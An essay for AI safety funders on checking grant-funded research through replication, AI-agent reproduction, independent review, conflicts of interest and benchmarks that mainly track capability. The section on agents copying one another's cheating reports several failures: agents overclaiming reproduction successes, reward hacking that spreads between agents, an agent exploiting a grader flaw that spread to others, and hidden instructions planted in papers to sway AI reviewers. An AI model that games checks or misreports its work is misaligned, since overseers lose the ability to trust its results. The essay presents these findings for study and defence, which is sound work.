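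Re-running the analysis would have been a poor test here, because the code would give the same output whether the data were real or invented. To check where the data came from, someone independent needed the original files and a contact at the company who could confirm having supplied them. With that access, a few emails might have settled the question in a week instead of almost six months.

Meanwhile, the paper kept circulating. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report from late March, about seven weeks after the review began, among its documents on the case.

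A funder of work on private data could require a letter from the company describing what it supplied, a named contact there, and permission for one outside reader to inspect the raw files. Some companies will refuse the inspection. The funder can still support the study, but should treat the results as unconfirmed.

### What AI agents can do

In PaperBench, a test from 2025, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. The best agent of early 2025 scored 21%, but scores include credit for partial work, so this doesn't mean it replicated a fifth of the papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on a subset that human researchers also attempted, the best agent scored 27% and the humans 41%. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), newer agents cost about $5 to $55 per paper on the same test.

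Agents are now very good at re-running code that already works, but they struggle much more when papers are missing materials. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) found this in *RECLAIM*, using 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they set one result to reproduce and a computing budget. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers that had released code, data and a trained model, and 27% of those that had released only code and data. For papers without code, the best rate was 15%.

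Each attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed success. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their price, so the strongest agents available would probably do better. It also had no human team try the same papers for comparison, so some of the failures may be due to problems in the papers. But most agents gave up early, and failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

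The agents' reports of their own success were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but an AI auditor that examined the logs and saved outputs confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed 10. Another underreported, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. A funder should therefore ask for the logs and ignore the agent's summary.

A successful reproduction is also stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose that 30% of results are wrong, and an agent reproduces 60% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. After a success, the chance that the result is correct rises from 70% to 97%. After a failure, it falls only to about 50%. It therefore makes sense to run a cheap agent first and save human checkers for the papers it can't reproduce.

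In a large public trial in 2026, run without close supervision, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 ICML papers over 19 days. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that automated judging verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, found 266 fully reproduced, and found a false or contested claim in 23%. Some authors confirmed errors in their papers and began correcting them. But separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and some of the supposed errors were the checkers' own mistakes.

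Some entries contained no reproduction. One, JIghomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, concerned an AI safety paper about detecting deception in models during training. The entry reports that a commercial model solved two of five maths problems, and it verified none of the paper's claims. A simple count of entries would still have included it as an independent check of a safety result.

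Involving the authors helps. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), agents checked 74 figures and 59 tables in a little over six hours of running time. Ten papers had unresolved problems, which went through a second check before the authors clarified or revised their work where necessary.

### When agents copy one another's cheating

Using several agents to guard against one agent's mistakes can make things worse if they see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only with code that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

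In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw one of them also cheated.

Models varied a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so choosing a well-behaved model is only a partial defence.

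These were programming tasks, and nobody has shown the same spread among agents that check research. But an agent that has to reproduce a published number has a similar shortcut, because it can copy the number. In the *RECLAIM* study, nine of 400 attempts repeated a number that came with the authors' files.

The precautions take little effort. Each checking agent should start in a fresh session without access to other agents' work, and the funder should, where possible, hide the published figure until the agent has reported its own. Vaid found that fresh agents given only a predecessor's notes cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents with no earlier exposure, while agents that continued the same conversation cheated 70% of the time. Early warnings also help. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents followed a cheater when nobody objected, but only two did after two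 warnings from honest agents.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical results can take much less work to verify. If a team writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. The check might take minutes or hours of computer time, and the person running it doesn't need to understand the argument. Ordinary written proofs don't get this check, and one of the errors confirmed in the ICML trial was a flawed theorem about robustness.

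The software that checks results must also be sound. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 AI agents worked on 71 open problems and correctly solved 37 in about an hour. One agent then found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The method spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The technology site tbreak reports that about a quarter of the agents warned others or complained but could not stop the cheating. A funder should therefore run the final check on a clean copy of the software that neither the grantee nor its agents can change, and look for steps the team assumed without proof.

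A valid proof doesn't show that the theorem matters for safety. For example, a team might prove that an image classifier gives the same answer whenever each pixel changes by less than 1%. The proof wouldn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes some pixels far more. Similarly, ARIA's sample target for a secure login server, described earlier, concerns an attacker who has no login, so a proof of it would not protect against someone with a stolen password. An expert has to read the theorem and its definitions and compare them with the danger the project was supposed to address, which might take a day even when a computer can check the proof in a minute.

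### When a replication pays for itself

Suppose a funder is about to spend $200,000 on a follow-up to a result that has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the follow-up will produce nothing of value. Another team offers to replicate the result first for $10,000, and would catch 80% of wrong results. It would therefore stop a doomed project in 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of cases, and the average saving is

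0.24 × $200,000 = $48,000

The replication will sometimes fail even though the result is correct. If this happens to 10% of correct results, the chance of a false alarm is 0.70 × 0.10 = 7%. The funder then cancels a good project. It keeps the $200,000 but loses whatever the follow-up would have been worth beyond that. If a successful follow-up is worth $300,000 to the funder, each false alarm costs $100,000, or $7,000 on average. The net gain is

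$48,000 − $10,000 − $7,000 = $31,000

With the other numbers unchanged, the replication pays for itself if the result has more than about a 12% chance of being wrong. If that chance stays at 30% and the follow-up is still worth one and a half times its cost, the replication pays for itself only if the follow-up costs at least about $49,000.

False alarms matter more when the follow-up is very valuable. In this example, seven of every 31 failed replications are of correct results. The funder could pay for a second replication after a failure and cancel only if both fail. The table shows the average gain from each policy, assuming the two teams make their mistakes independently.

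| Value of a successful follow-up | Cancel after one failure | Cancel after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $31,000 | $24,600 |
| $500,000 | $17,000 | $23,200 |
| $700,000 | $3,000 | $21,800 |

The second replication is worth paying for if a successful follow-up is worth more than about $400,000. Two runs of the same AI model would not be independent replications, because both may well misread the same sentence in the paper.

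The 30% is the hardest number to estimate. SCORE found that people can make useful guesses, as two groups of forecasters correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication outcomes. A funder could ask five researchers outside the team to write down their estimates separately, which might take each of them half an hour. Three automated forecasting systems did not perform consistently well, but they came from a programme that began in 2019, and newer models may do better.

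Sometimes the follow-up project can test the original result more cheaply than a separate replication. If the follow-up team would discover the error after spending $50,000, and the funder would then stop the project, a wrong result wastes only a quarter as much. The replication then saves $12,000 on average, which is $5,000 less than the combined cost of the replication and its false alarms. The funder would do better to make repeating the original result the follow-up's first milestone, and release the next tranche only when the team has done it.

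## Getting a review that is independent

A replication might confirm that a lie detector scores 84% on fresh dialogues, but it won't settle whether those dialogues resemble anything a deceptive model would write, or whether the paper's conclusion goes further than its data. Those questions take judgement, so the funder needs a reviewer with no stake in the project, its team or the funder itself.

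### The procedure

1. Decide the question. If the funder only asks whether the work is good, each reviewer will judge something different. "Does the evidence show that the detector works on models it wasn't built for?" is narrow enough that two reviewers who disagree are at least disagreeing about the same thing.
2. Choose the reviewers. The team can suggest names and object to others, but someone else should pick. Ideally that isn't the programme officer who made the grant, who would like it to look like a good decision.
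3. Ask about conflicts in writing before sending any files. It helps to be specific and ask about shared employers, joint papers, close friendships and applications for the same money.
4. Give access to the evidence, including raw outputs and failed runs as well as the finished paper.
5. Collect a written judgement from each reviewer before any of them talk to each other. Otherwise the most senior person's opinion may become everyone's. Reviewers can change their minds after a discussion, and the funder should keep both versions.
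6. Publish the review with the team's reply. The team can point out factual mistakes, but the reviewers decide what to conclude.

Two reviewers working for two days each might cost $2,000 to $4,000. That is reasonable for a $200,000 grant.

### Who does the reviewing

The costs below are rough estimates.

| | Journal or conference | Commissioned experts | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this paper deserve a place? | Whatever the funder asks | Whatever the agreement covers |
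| Who picks the reviewers | Editors or organisers | The funder | The funder, or the organisation under review |
| What they see | The paper and any files sent with it | Whatever the award lets them see | Sometimes internal records and staff |
| Time | Months | A few weeks | Weeks to months |
| Cost to the funder | Nothing | $1,000–$2,000 per reviewer | From about $20,000 to several hundred thousand |
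| Main weakness | May not answer the funder's question | The funder may pick friendly people | Few organisations can do it |

Conference review costs the funder nothing because volunteers do it. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, had more than 9,000 unpaid committee members in 2021 and took four months to reach its decisions, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The conference published the reviews of accepted papers but kept those of rejected papers private unless the papers' authors released them. A grantee with a rejected paper therefore has several expert reviews that the funder has never seen. An award could require the grantee to share them, since they may be the most useful criticism the project gets.

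### How often reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice tested its own reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 test, in which the conference's two chairs took about 170 of 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the test with many more papers, without telling the committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
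| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected disagreement if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 23% disagreement rate is low mainly because both committees rejected most papers. In 2021 they agreed to accept only 99 papers and split on 203.

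Many of these splits were close. If we count near misses as agreement, the 23% falls to 16%. The organisers later showed some committee leaders the other committee's reviews. The leaders described the paper as borderline in 48% of their responses and conceded that the other committee had been right in only 7%. But some disagreements were more serious, because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

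The committees agreed least about the top papers. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. The committees also considered what a broad audience would enjoy, so these choices may be more subjective than judgements of quality. Still, a funder who wants to renew only its best two or three projects shouldn't rely on one panel's favourites.

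The results also make "publish at a leading conference" a poor milestone, because a team with a borderline paper could lose its next tranche based on which reviewers it got. Reviewers probably agree more often on narrow factual questions, such as whether a test set leaked into the training data, but neither experiment measured this.

### What averaging fixes

Adding reviewers reduces the effect of individual moods, tastes and misreadings. In 2021, the two committees' average initial scores had a correlation of 0.575. If each committee had three reviewers who judged independently, we can work out what other panel sizes would give. The Spearman–Brown formula, from psychological testing, relates the correlation between two panels of *k* reviewers to the correlation *r* between two single reviewers:

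correlation = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If two panels of three reviewers have a correlation of 0.575, the correlation between two single reviewers, *r*, is about 0.31, and the correlation between two panels of six would be about 0.73. Moving from one reviewer to three therefore raises the correlation more than moving from three to six, and each extra reviewer costs the same.

Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't reduce an error that they all share. Suppose a panel of insiders scores a project out of ten. They all like the team's general approach, so they score the project one point too high, and each also makes a random error of typically 1.5 points. A panel of outsiders has no shared preference, but its members know less about the subject, so their random errors are typically 2 points. The average of *n* insiders' scores will typically be wrong by √(1² + 1.5²/*n*) points, and the average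 of *n* outsiders' scores by 2/√*n* points.

| Reviewers | Typical error, insiders | Typical error, outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.12 | 0.67 |

In this example, one insider is better than one outsider, but four outsiders do as well as any number of insiders could. The error sizes are invented, and in a field with a weaker shared preference, it would take more outsiders to match the insiders.

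Averaging scores can also hide the most important finding in a set of reviews. If two reviewers give a paper 8 and 7 and a third gives it 2 after finding that the answers leaked into the test, the average of 5.7 suggests a mediocre paper rather than a good-looking one with a possibly fatal error. Someone should check the leak before averaging the scores. NeurIPS did something similar in its 2021 experiment, accepting a paper if either committee wanted it unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers on those grounds, and in two more cases the committees couldn't agree on whether the flaw was fatal.

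### When the reviewers know the team

Shared preferences are likely in AI safety because the field is small. Suppose 40 people in the world could properly follow a paper on one interpretability method. Twelve have written papers with the team, eight work for the company whose model the paper studied, and ten are applying for the same funding. That leaves ten possible reviewers, and perhaps half of them will be too busy.

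A reviewer's ties to a project or its funder can bias a review in either direction. A former colleague may be too kind, and a rival too harsh. A past grantee of the same funder may avoid saying that the funder wasted its money. Funders can't assume that these biases cancel out, since they choose the panel and usually know more friends of the project than enemies.

In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself, because they would normally treat an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few staff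 for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has.

Despite these ties, METR has criticised Anthropic's work quite sharply in public, as the reviews below show. We can't tell from those reviews whether it would have been harsher without the ties. Disclosing the ties lets readers take them into account, but it doesn't remove their effect.

Public research agencies usually bar reviewers who work at the applicant's institution, supervised the applicant or recently wrote a paper with them. AI safety is a small field, so applying every such rule strictly could leave nobody who understands the work. It seems reasonable to exclude people with money at stake, relatives, current collaborators and direct competitors, and to allow someone with an old joint paper if the published review mentions it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar minimum for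 outside evaluators of the company's models, who shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially. A panel member with a conflict should stay out of the discussion as well as the vote, because they could sway other members' votes.

A funder can also have an insider explain the method and answer technical questions without giving a verdict, while a statistician and a security engineer from outside the field judge whether the evidence supports the claim. UK AISI divided the work similarly for the Alignment Project. Its staff helped teams with their plans, and expert reviewers then assessed the proposals.

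A good argument against strict separation is that people close to a project know things that outsiders don't. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, makes this argument in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). He thinks the best places to give are those where the donor has local knowledge, partly because other funders will already have taken the opportunities that are easy to recognise. This seems right for finding projects, but the argument is weaker for checking whether a finished project did what its team reported, because an outsider can read the files.

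The fund's recommenders also work through a process that Mowshowitz calls "highly time constrained". In both 2024 and 2025 he worked well beyond the required hours, but he still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. In a small field, one of the quickest rules for reviewers is to favour applicants they already trust, so a shortage of time can bias them towards people they know.

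### What the reviewers can see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide some of the best evidence on access. They assess a company's claims about its own models rather than grant-funded work, but in both cases the people being checked hold the evidence that reviewers need.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

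A careful outsider with only the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring, and more expertise would not have supplied the missing examples. The reviewers' access was still modest, since they relied entirely on the internal report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

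Extra evidence can also make a reviewer more favourable. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. If METR had published only its verdict, readers wouldn't have learned how weak the report's own evidence was.

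METR later got much more access. It analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of how fast the company's progress was accelerating. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

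That last term would suit a grant whose results are too hazardous or commercially sensitive to publish. The reviewer might also write two judgements, one after reading the public paper and another after reading the private files. If they differ, the funder can publish whether the second was more or less favourable without revealing what caused the change. Writing both might take an extra hour, and it would help readers judge how far to trust the public version.

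Reviewers don't all need the same access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators with the narrowest access need approval to publish. Those with more access can publish without approval, but the company can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly. The six METR staff with the most access have company hardware and office space, but can't see customer data or model architecture. For grants, it would make more sense to let even the reviewer with the narrowest access publish freely, because a team that can block an unfavorable review can make its record look better than it is. Experts also worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators, which is a good reason not to let grantees choose theirs.

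### Publishing the review

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She points out that outsiders can't tell from a verdict alone whether the reviewers did a good job. When reviewers explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can form their own view, and companies have a harder time getting away with hiring friendly evaluators. She admits that METR's own practice has limits. For one investigation, it published a methods appendix but not its prompts or code.

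Readers should be able to see any changes made to a review after the team has replied. METR published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences, and recommended the original. Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with both an internal review and METR's. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it could compare what the public would see with the full text.

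The Unjournal regularly pays experts to evaluate papers that are already public, mainly in economics and other social science. It asks them for numerical ratings with a range of uncertainty, and publishes their evaluations with any response from the authors. It doesn't accept or reject papers, so reviewers can spend their time on what is right and wrong with them. An AI safety funder could do the same for a few important papers a year. It should pay reviewers a flat fee, whatever their verdict, and find someone else to commission the reviews if an AI company is paying.

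Reviewers can be timid when their reviews are public, especially junior researchers who may soon need a job from the team under review. The funder can keep such a reviewer's name private while publishing the review and any conflicts of interest. A rival can use anonymity to be unfair, but the team's published reply provides some protection.

Reviews take time from grantees too. Mowshowitz argues that researchers who must keep justifying their work become less productive and less ambitious, and he favours unconditional support for people with a strong record. This is a good reason for reviewers to wait until the work is finished and to use files the team already has.

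### AI reviewers

AI models are already useful for finding specific errors, as the code audits described earlier show, because a person can check each one. An overall rating is much harder to check, which is one reason to keep the panel even though a model can review a paper in minutes for a few dollars.

When language models act as evaluators, they tend to favour their own output. A model reviewing papers could therefore prefer one it helped write over a better one written by a person. Many grantees now write with the same few models that a funder would use as reviewers. Reviewing with a different company's model may help, but that model could share some of the same biases.

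Conflicts of interest can arise here too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section of about two pages called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which the company's model comments on an assessment of Anthropic's own models. Its comments may be useful if people can verify them, but the model is not an independent reviewer.

Authors can also game an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in a paper to review it positively. Converting the paper to plain text and having a person look through it should catch the simplest attempts. Hazardous or confidential files shouldn't go to a commercial model unless the award allows it.

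A sensible arrangement is for the human reviewers to submit their own judgements before they see the model's list of possible errors, which gives the page or line for each. The reviewers can then check the list and revise their reviews if it contains something they missed. If they see the list first, they may check only the passages it flags.

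## Judging whether the work was useful

Suppose the lie detector passes every check so far. The code runs, a second team gets the same accuracy, and the reviewers find the test dialogues realistic. These checks all concern the output. An outcome is a change that happens because the output exists, such as an AI company running the detector before each release and holding back a model that fails. Outcomes are much harder to check because they happen later and inside other organisations, and they usually have several causes.

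It can even be unclear whether an outcome is good. One grant in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* supported a proposal to change how Seattle votes. The proposal failed, but a rival reform that its opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. The review leaves open whether that counts as a success.

### What would have happened anyway

A grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter. If another funder would have paid for the same project four months later, the grant only made the project happen four months sooner.

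Manifund backed the research group Timaeus in 2023. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), says Manifund's regrantors were the group's first funders, though not its biggest, and argues that getting money months earlier matters when AI moves so fast. That is plausible, but the claim comes from the organisation that made the grant. To check it, someone would have to ask the later funders whether, and when, they would have funded Timaeus without Manifund's grant.

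A rough calculation at least makes explicit the assumption about whether the project would have been funded anyway. If a project is worth $500,000 to the funder and there is a 60% chance that someone else would have paid for it, the grant adds 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000, plus the value of any time saved. It also frees the other funder's money for something else, though that benefit is hard to trace.

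Shared funding makes it harder to judge what difference each funder made. Suppose two funders each pay half of a project worth $1 million. If the project needed both, each can truthfully say that it wouldn't have happened without them, and together they claim $2 million of credit. If either would have paid the full cost alone, neither made any difference. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what each funder adds over every order in which they could have joined. It gives each of them $500,000 in both cases. The credit then adds up to $1 million, but a funder can't tell from its share whether its money was needed.

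The best time to ask applicants what they would do with half the money or none is before the grant starts. They have a reason to say they would stop, so it also helps to look at what rejected applicants did. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. In two years, UK AISI could check whether the other 41 teams did the work anyway. If half of them did, much of the funded work might also have happened without the grants.

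### Signs that someone used the work

Citations are the easiest sign of usefulness to count, but a paper can also collect them because it is wrong and people keep correcting it, or because it came out early and later papers list it in their introductions. Authors can cite themselves and their friends, and the many thin papers described earlier add more reference lists for a paper to appear in. Reading ten of the citing papers takes an hour or two and shows whether any of them built on the method.

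Code reuse is better evidence, since installing someone else's software takes some effort. Public download and star counts are weak evidence, though, because automated systems can download a package thousands of times a week, and people can buy the "stars" that users give a repository. It is much harder to fake a project by another team that would stop working without the code.

Adoption by a developer or regulator is closest to what funders want, and it is also where it matters most what would have happened without the work. A company may mention a grantee's test in a safety report after building nearly the same test itself, or a regulator may cite a paper to support a decision it had already made. The funder can ask the adopter what it would have used otherwise and whether any result ever changed a decision. An adopter friendly with the grantee may give a generous answer, so it helps to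 ask for a dated example.

A grantee's later job doesn't show that the grant helped, because a strong candidate might have been hired without it. A new job can also move someone away from useful work. If a company hires the only two outside auditors of its models, the funder can report both hires as successes even though the public has lost those auditors.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

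The best-known outside evaluation of AI safety grants is small and several years old. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked at grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, which left 23 covering AI safety and other long-term causes.

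Sempere briefly searched Google and two discussion sites for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone. He aimed for 80% of the value in 20% of the time, but doesn't say how many hours it took. He judged each grant against its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
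| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private because he worried that a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken an honest risk. He published two. The first covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. The nine videos that followed averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 before, so each view cost a few cents. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that view counts don't show whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which is the important question. The second covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser reported that the money kept it open until it could support itself, and Sempere rated the grant as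 successful as expected.

Sempere summed up the results as a 30–40% success rate, which is hard to derive from the table. Only 26% of the grants did better than expected, but 48% did at least as well as expected. That rises to 65% without the six grants he knew little about, which made up more than a third of the money. When he followed up on some of the grants, a few grantees with little trace online seemed to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

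Readers disagreed about what the rate meant. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. One commenter thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another set aside the unknown grants and saw roughly equal numbers of pleasant surprises, expected results and disappointments, which suggests that the fund's expectations were about right.

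The table can't settle this, because it counts grants but doesn't measure how much good each one did. As another commenter pointed out, a single grant could have produced 99% of the benefit. A funder that accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes needs a separate category for those successes, but Sempere's top category could include both a pleasant surprise and a project that changed the field. There was also no other fund to compare this one with.

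Sempere also observed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. This observation is more useful for choosing grants, and it favours applicants with a track record. But he saw a drawback in its suggestion that people should do the work for free first and get paid later.

### Later evaluations

In the 2024 discussion of the video-game grant under *Review of Past Grants*, a Long-Term Future Fund manager agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluations. He wrote that it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results, though he didn't explain what was wrong with them. He wanted to make the problem a priority for the following half-year and listed the areas that most needed evaluation, starting with technical AI safety.

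A commenter in another thread suggested spending 2% of grant money on outside evaluation. For a fund that gives $1 million a year, that would come to $60,000 over three years, enough to pay a competent person for four to six months. The same commenter wanted funders to label long shots in advance, so that nobody could reclassify a grant as a long shot after it failed.

More recent reviews mostly come from the people who chose the grants. The 2025 ACX review covered every grant, including the failures, which makes it more informative than most. Richardson discusses Manifund's successes and some grants it now considers poor fits. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former manager, lists grants that stand out as "great", including those to Robert Miles and SERI MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers, but doesn't show how the rest did. Miles also appears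 in Sempere's evaluation, which is mildly reassuring about that grant.

The founders of grantmaking.ai hope to find more evaluators. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public record of each reviewer's assessments, which could lead to a paid role choosing grants. That prospect might attract careful people with no connection to the funders, but it might also discourage them from criticising a fund they hope to work for.

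Training programmes should be among the easier things to evaluate, because their participants can be compared with rejected applicants who were nearly as strong. In an invented example, a $2 million programme trains 40 fellows, and 30 of them work in AI safety a year later. Of the 40 applicants who narrowly missed a place, 22 also work in AI safety. The programme therefore seems to have added eight people to the field at $250,000 each, rather than 30 at about $67,000 each.

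Even this comparison is imprecise, because with 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-percentage-point gap runs from about zero to 40. A programme would need several years of applicants for a precise answer, and it would have to track down rejected applicants, who have little reason to reply. Offering them $50 each for a five-minute survey would cost at most $2,000 for a group this size. The count also doesn't measure how good anyone's research is.

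### When a safety score mainly measures capability

Technical projects often cite a better score on a safety benchmark as evidence that they were useful. But many of these scores rise whenever models become more capable, so a grantee can show progress by testing a newer model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such benchmarks were, and lists the wish to appeal to grantmakers among the reasons capability work is presented as safety work.

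The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis to find the single combination of these scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are in the same order, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. All safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

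| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
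| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were nearly general-ability tests themselves. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability in this way.

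The paper's clearest example is calibration, meaning whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A model with 60% confidence in each answer that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one with 90% confidence that is right 90% of the time. But the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, purely because the second is more accurate. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

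A safety property can still be important if it correlates highly with capabilities, but the correlation suggests that more capable models will probably improve on it without a grant. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is useful, since a benchmark made of random numbers would also have one.

These results describe models from 2024, and later work has found different patterns for different risks. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from some of the same researchers, separates honesty from accuracy. It compares a model's answers about the same claim with and without pressure to lie, and counts a lie when the pressured answer conflicts with the other. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a correlation of 87.3%), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose harmful tools, and found almost no correlation between safety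 and general quality (about 0.10).

Results from the newest models are also inconclusive. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and slightly lower on avoiding harm. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys the field and finds that some safety properties improve with scale, others get worse, and many are flat or mixed.

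But the problem Ren and colleagues described persists. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models that plan physical tasks for robots. Larger open-source models produced more safe plans, mainly because more of their plans worked. If half of a model's workable plans are safe, raising the workable share from 40% to 80% raises the share of safe plans from 20% to 40%, even though a workable plan is no more likely to be safe than before.

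Some safety scores are poor measures regardless of how they relate to capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four benchmarks for AI agents. In one, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and about 53% of them are. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

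The benchmarks also ranked models very differently. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B, a small one, scored best at not completing harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless records. The first score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

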